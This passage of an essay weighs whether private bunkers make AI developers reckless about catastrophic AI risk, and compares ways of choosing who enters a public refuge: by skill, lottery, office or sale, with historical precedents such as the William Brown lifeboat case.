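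Bunkers are likely to make developers much more reckless about a hostile AI only if the developers believe that a bunker could survive one. Altman apparently believes that none could. For owners who do feel protected, a false sense of safety would do as much harm as a justified one. Hoffman said that a retreat can work as a "safety blanket" for people who are scared, which suggests that some owners have not estimated how likely their bunkers are to work.

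Even 1.33 percent is probably too high, because surviving in a bunker would not give the developer back his friends, his company or the world outside. The possible gain, G, looks like the bigger problem. Doubling it doubles the risk he will accept, and a bunker would need at least an even chance of working to have the same effect. A law that made developers pay for the harm they caused would therefore do more than one that banned their shelters.

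The argument that private bunkers make AI developers less cautious is stronger for lesser harms. A well-stocked ranch may protect its owner quite well from riots, blackouts or a war over AI, and Sutskever said he wanted a bunker for protection from such conflict. A developer with somewhere safe to go might worry less about causing these disasters. Most people outside the shelter would survive them, so it would add almost nothing to recovery.

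Some people would object to private bunkers even if having one changed nobody's behaviour, because it seems unfair that those who profited from a danger should have the best odds of surviving it. The complaint is reasonable, but destroying the bunkers would only make everyone's odds equally bad. Taxing AI companies to pay for public food stocks would be a better response.

### Choosing who enters a public refuge

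A government that built a refuge would have to pick its residents. Choosing by skill has the most obvious appeal, because a group with a doctor, farmers and mechanics is more likely to survive and rebuild. But judgements of usefulness easily become judgements of personal worth. In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get scarce kidney dialysis, using criteria such as income, church membership and community service. Critics pointed out that such a committee would have let an awkward nonconformist die. A refuge committee would have even less information to work with, since nobody knows which skills the survivors would need.

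A lottery avoids that, and Jebari would choose his 150 residents much as courts choose jurors. But a random group may be unable to keep itself alive. If three people in 1,000 are doctors, the chance that 150 people include none is

0.997¹⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If a shelter filled 150 places by lottery from a population in which one person in 100 farms, there would be a 22 percent chance of selecting no farmers. The lottery's fairness would also be worth very little to each person, because in a country of 330 million everyone's chance of a place would be about one in 2.2 million. People outside would benefit more from knowing that humanity might recover than from such a small chance of a place.

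Governments chose people for their Cold War bunkers by the office they held. This is quick, and somebody has to give orders. But leaders without a country are just a group of mostly older people, and their decisions may have caused the disaster. An American court once took the view that office can instead oblige people to give up their places. In 1841, sailors from the sinking ship *William Brown* threw more than a dozen passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat and kept their own places. At the trial of one sailor, Alexander Holmes, the judge said that sailors not needed to work the boat should be sacrificed before any passengers, because sailors owed passengers protection. He said people with equal claims should draw lots. Holmes was convicted of manslaughter.

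Selling places would at least raise money. If a refuge for 200 people cost $1 billion, 50 buyers paying $20 million each would cover it, leaving 150 places to give away. Selling places might be the only way to build a refuge if voters refused to pay. But the buyers could include people who had grown rich from the dangerous AI systems, and they might expect to be in charge. Residents who had not paid would have the same reason as Rushkoff's guards to ask what the buyers were still contributing.

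The best rule is probably close to the judge's. Planners would list the few skills the group could not do without, draw lots among volunteers who had them, and fill the remaining places by a general lottery. Whoever wrote the list could still favour certain people, but publishing the criteria in advance would make this harder to hide.

AI developers would be an awkward case under this rule. Survivors might need a few of them to recognise dormant copies of the AI, but the judge's reasoning suggests that those who ran the companies should have the last claim to a place. Barring executives would do little to make them more careful, since a one in 2.2 million chance of a place is too small to rely on anyway. A ban would matter only if a government had been planning to reserve places for them.
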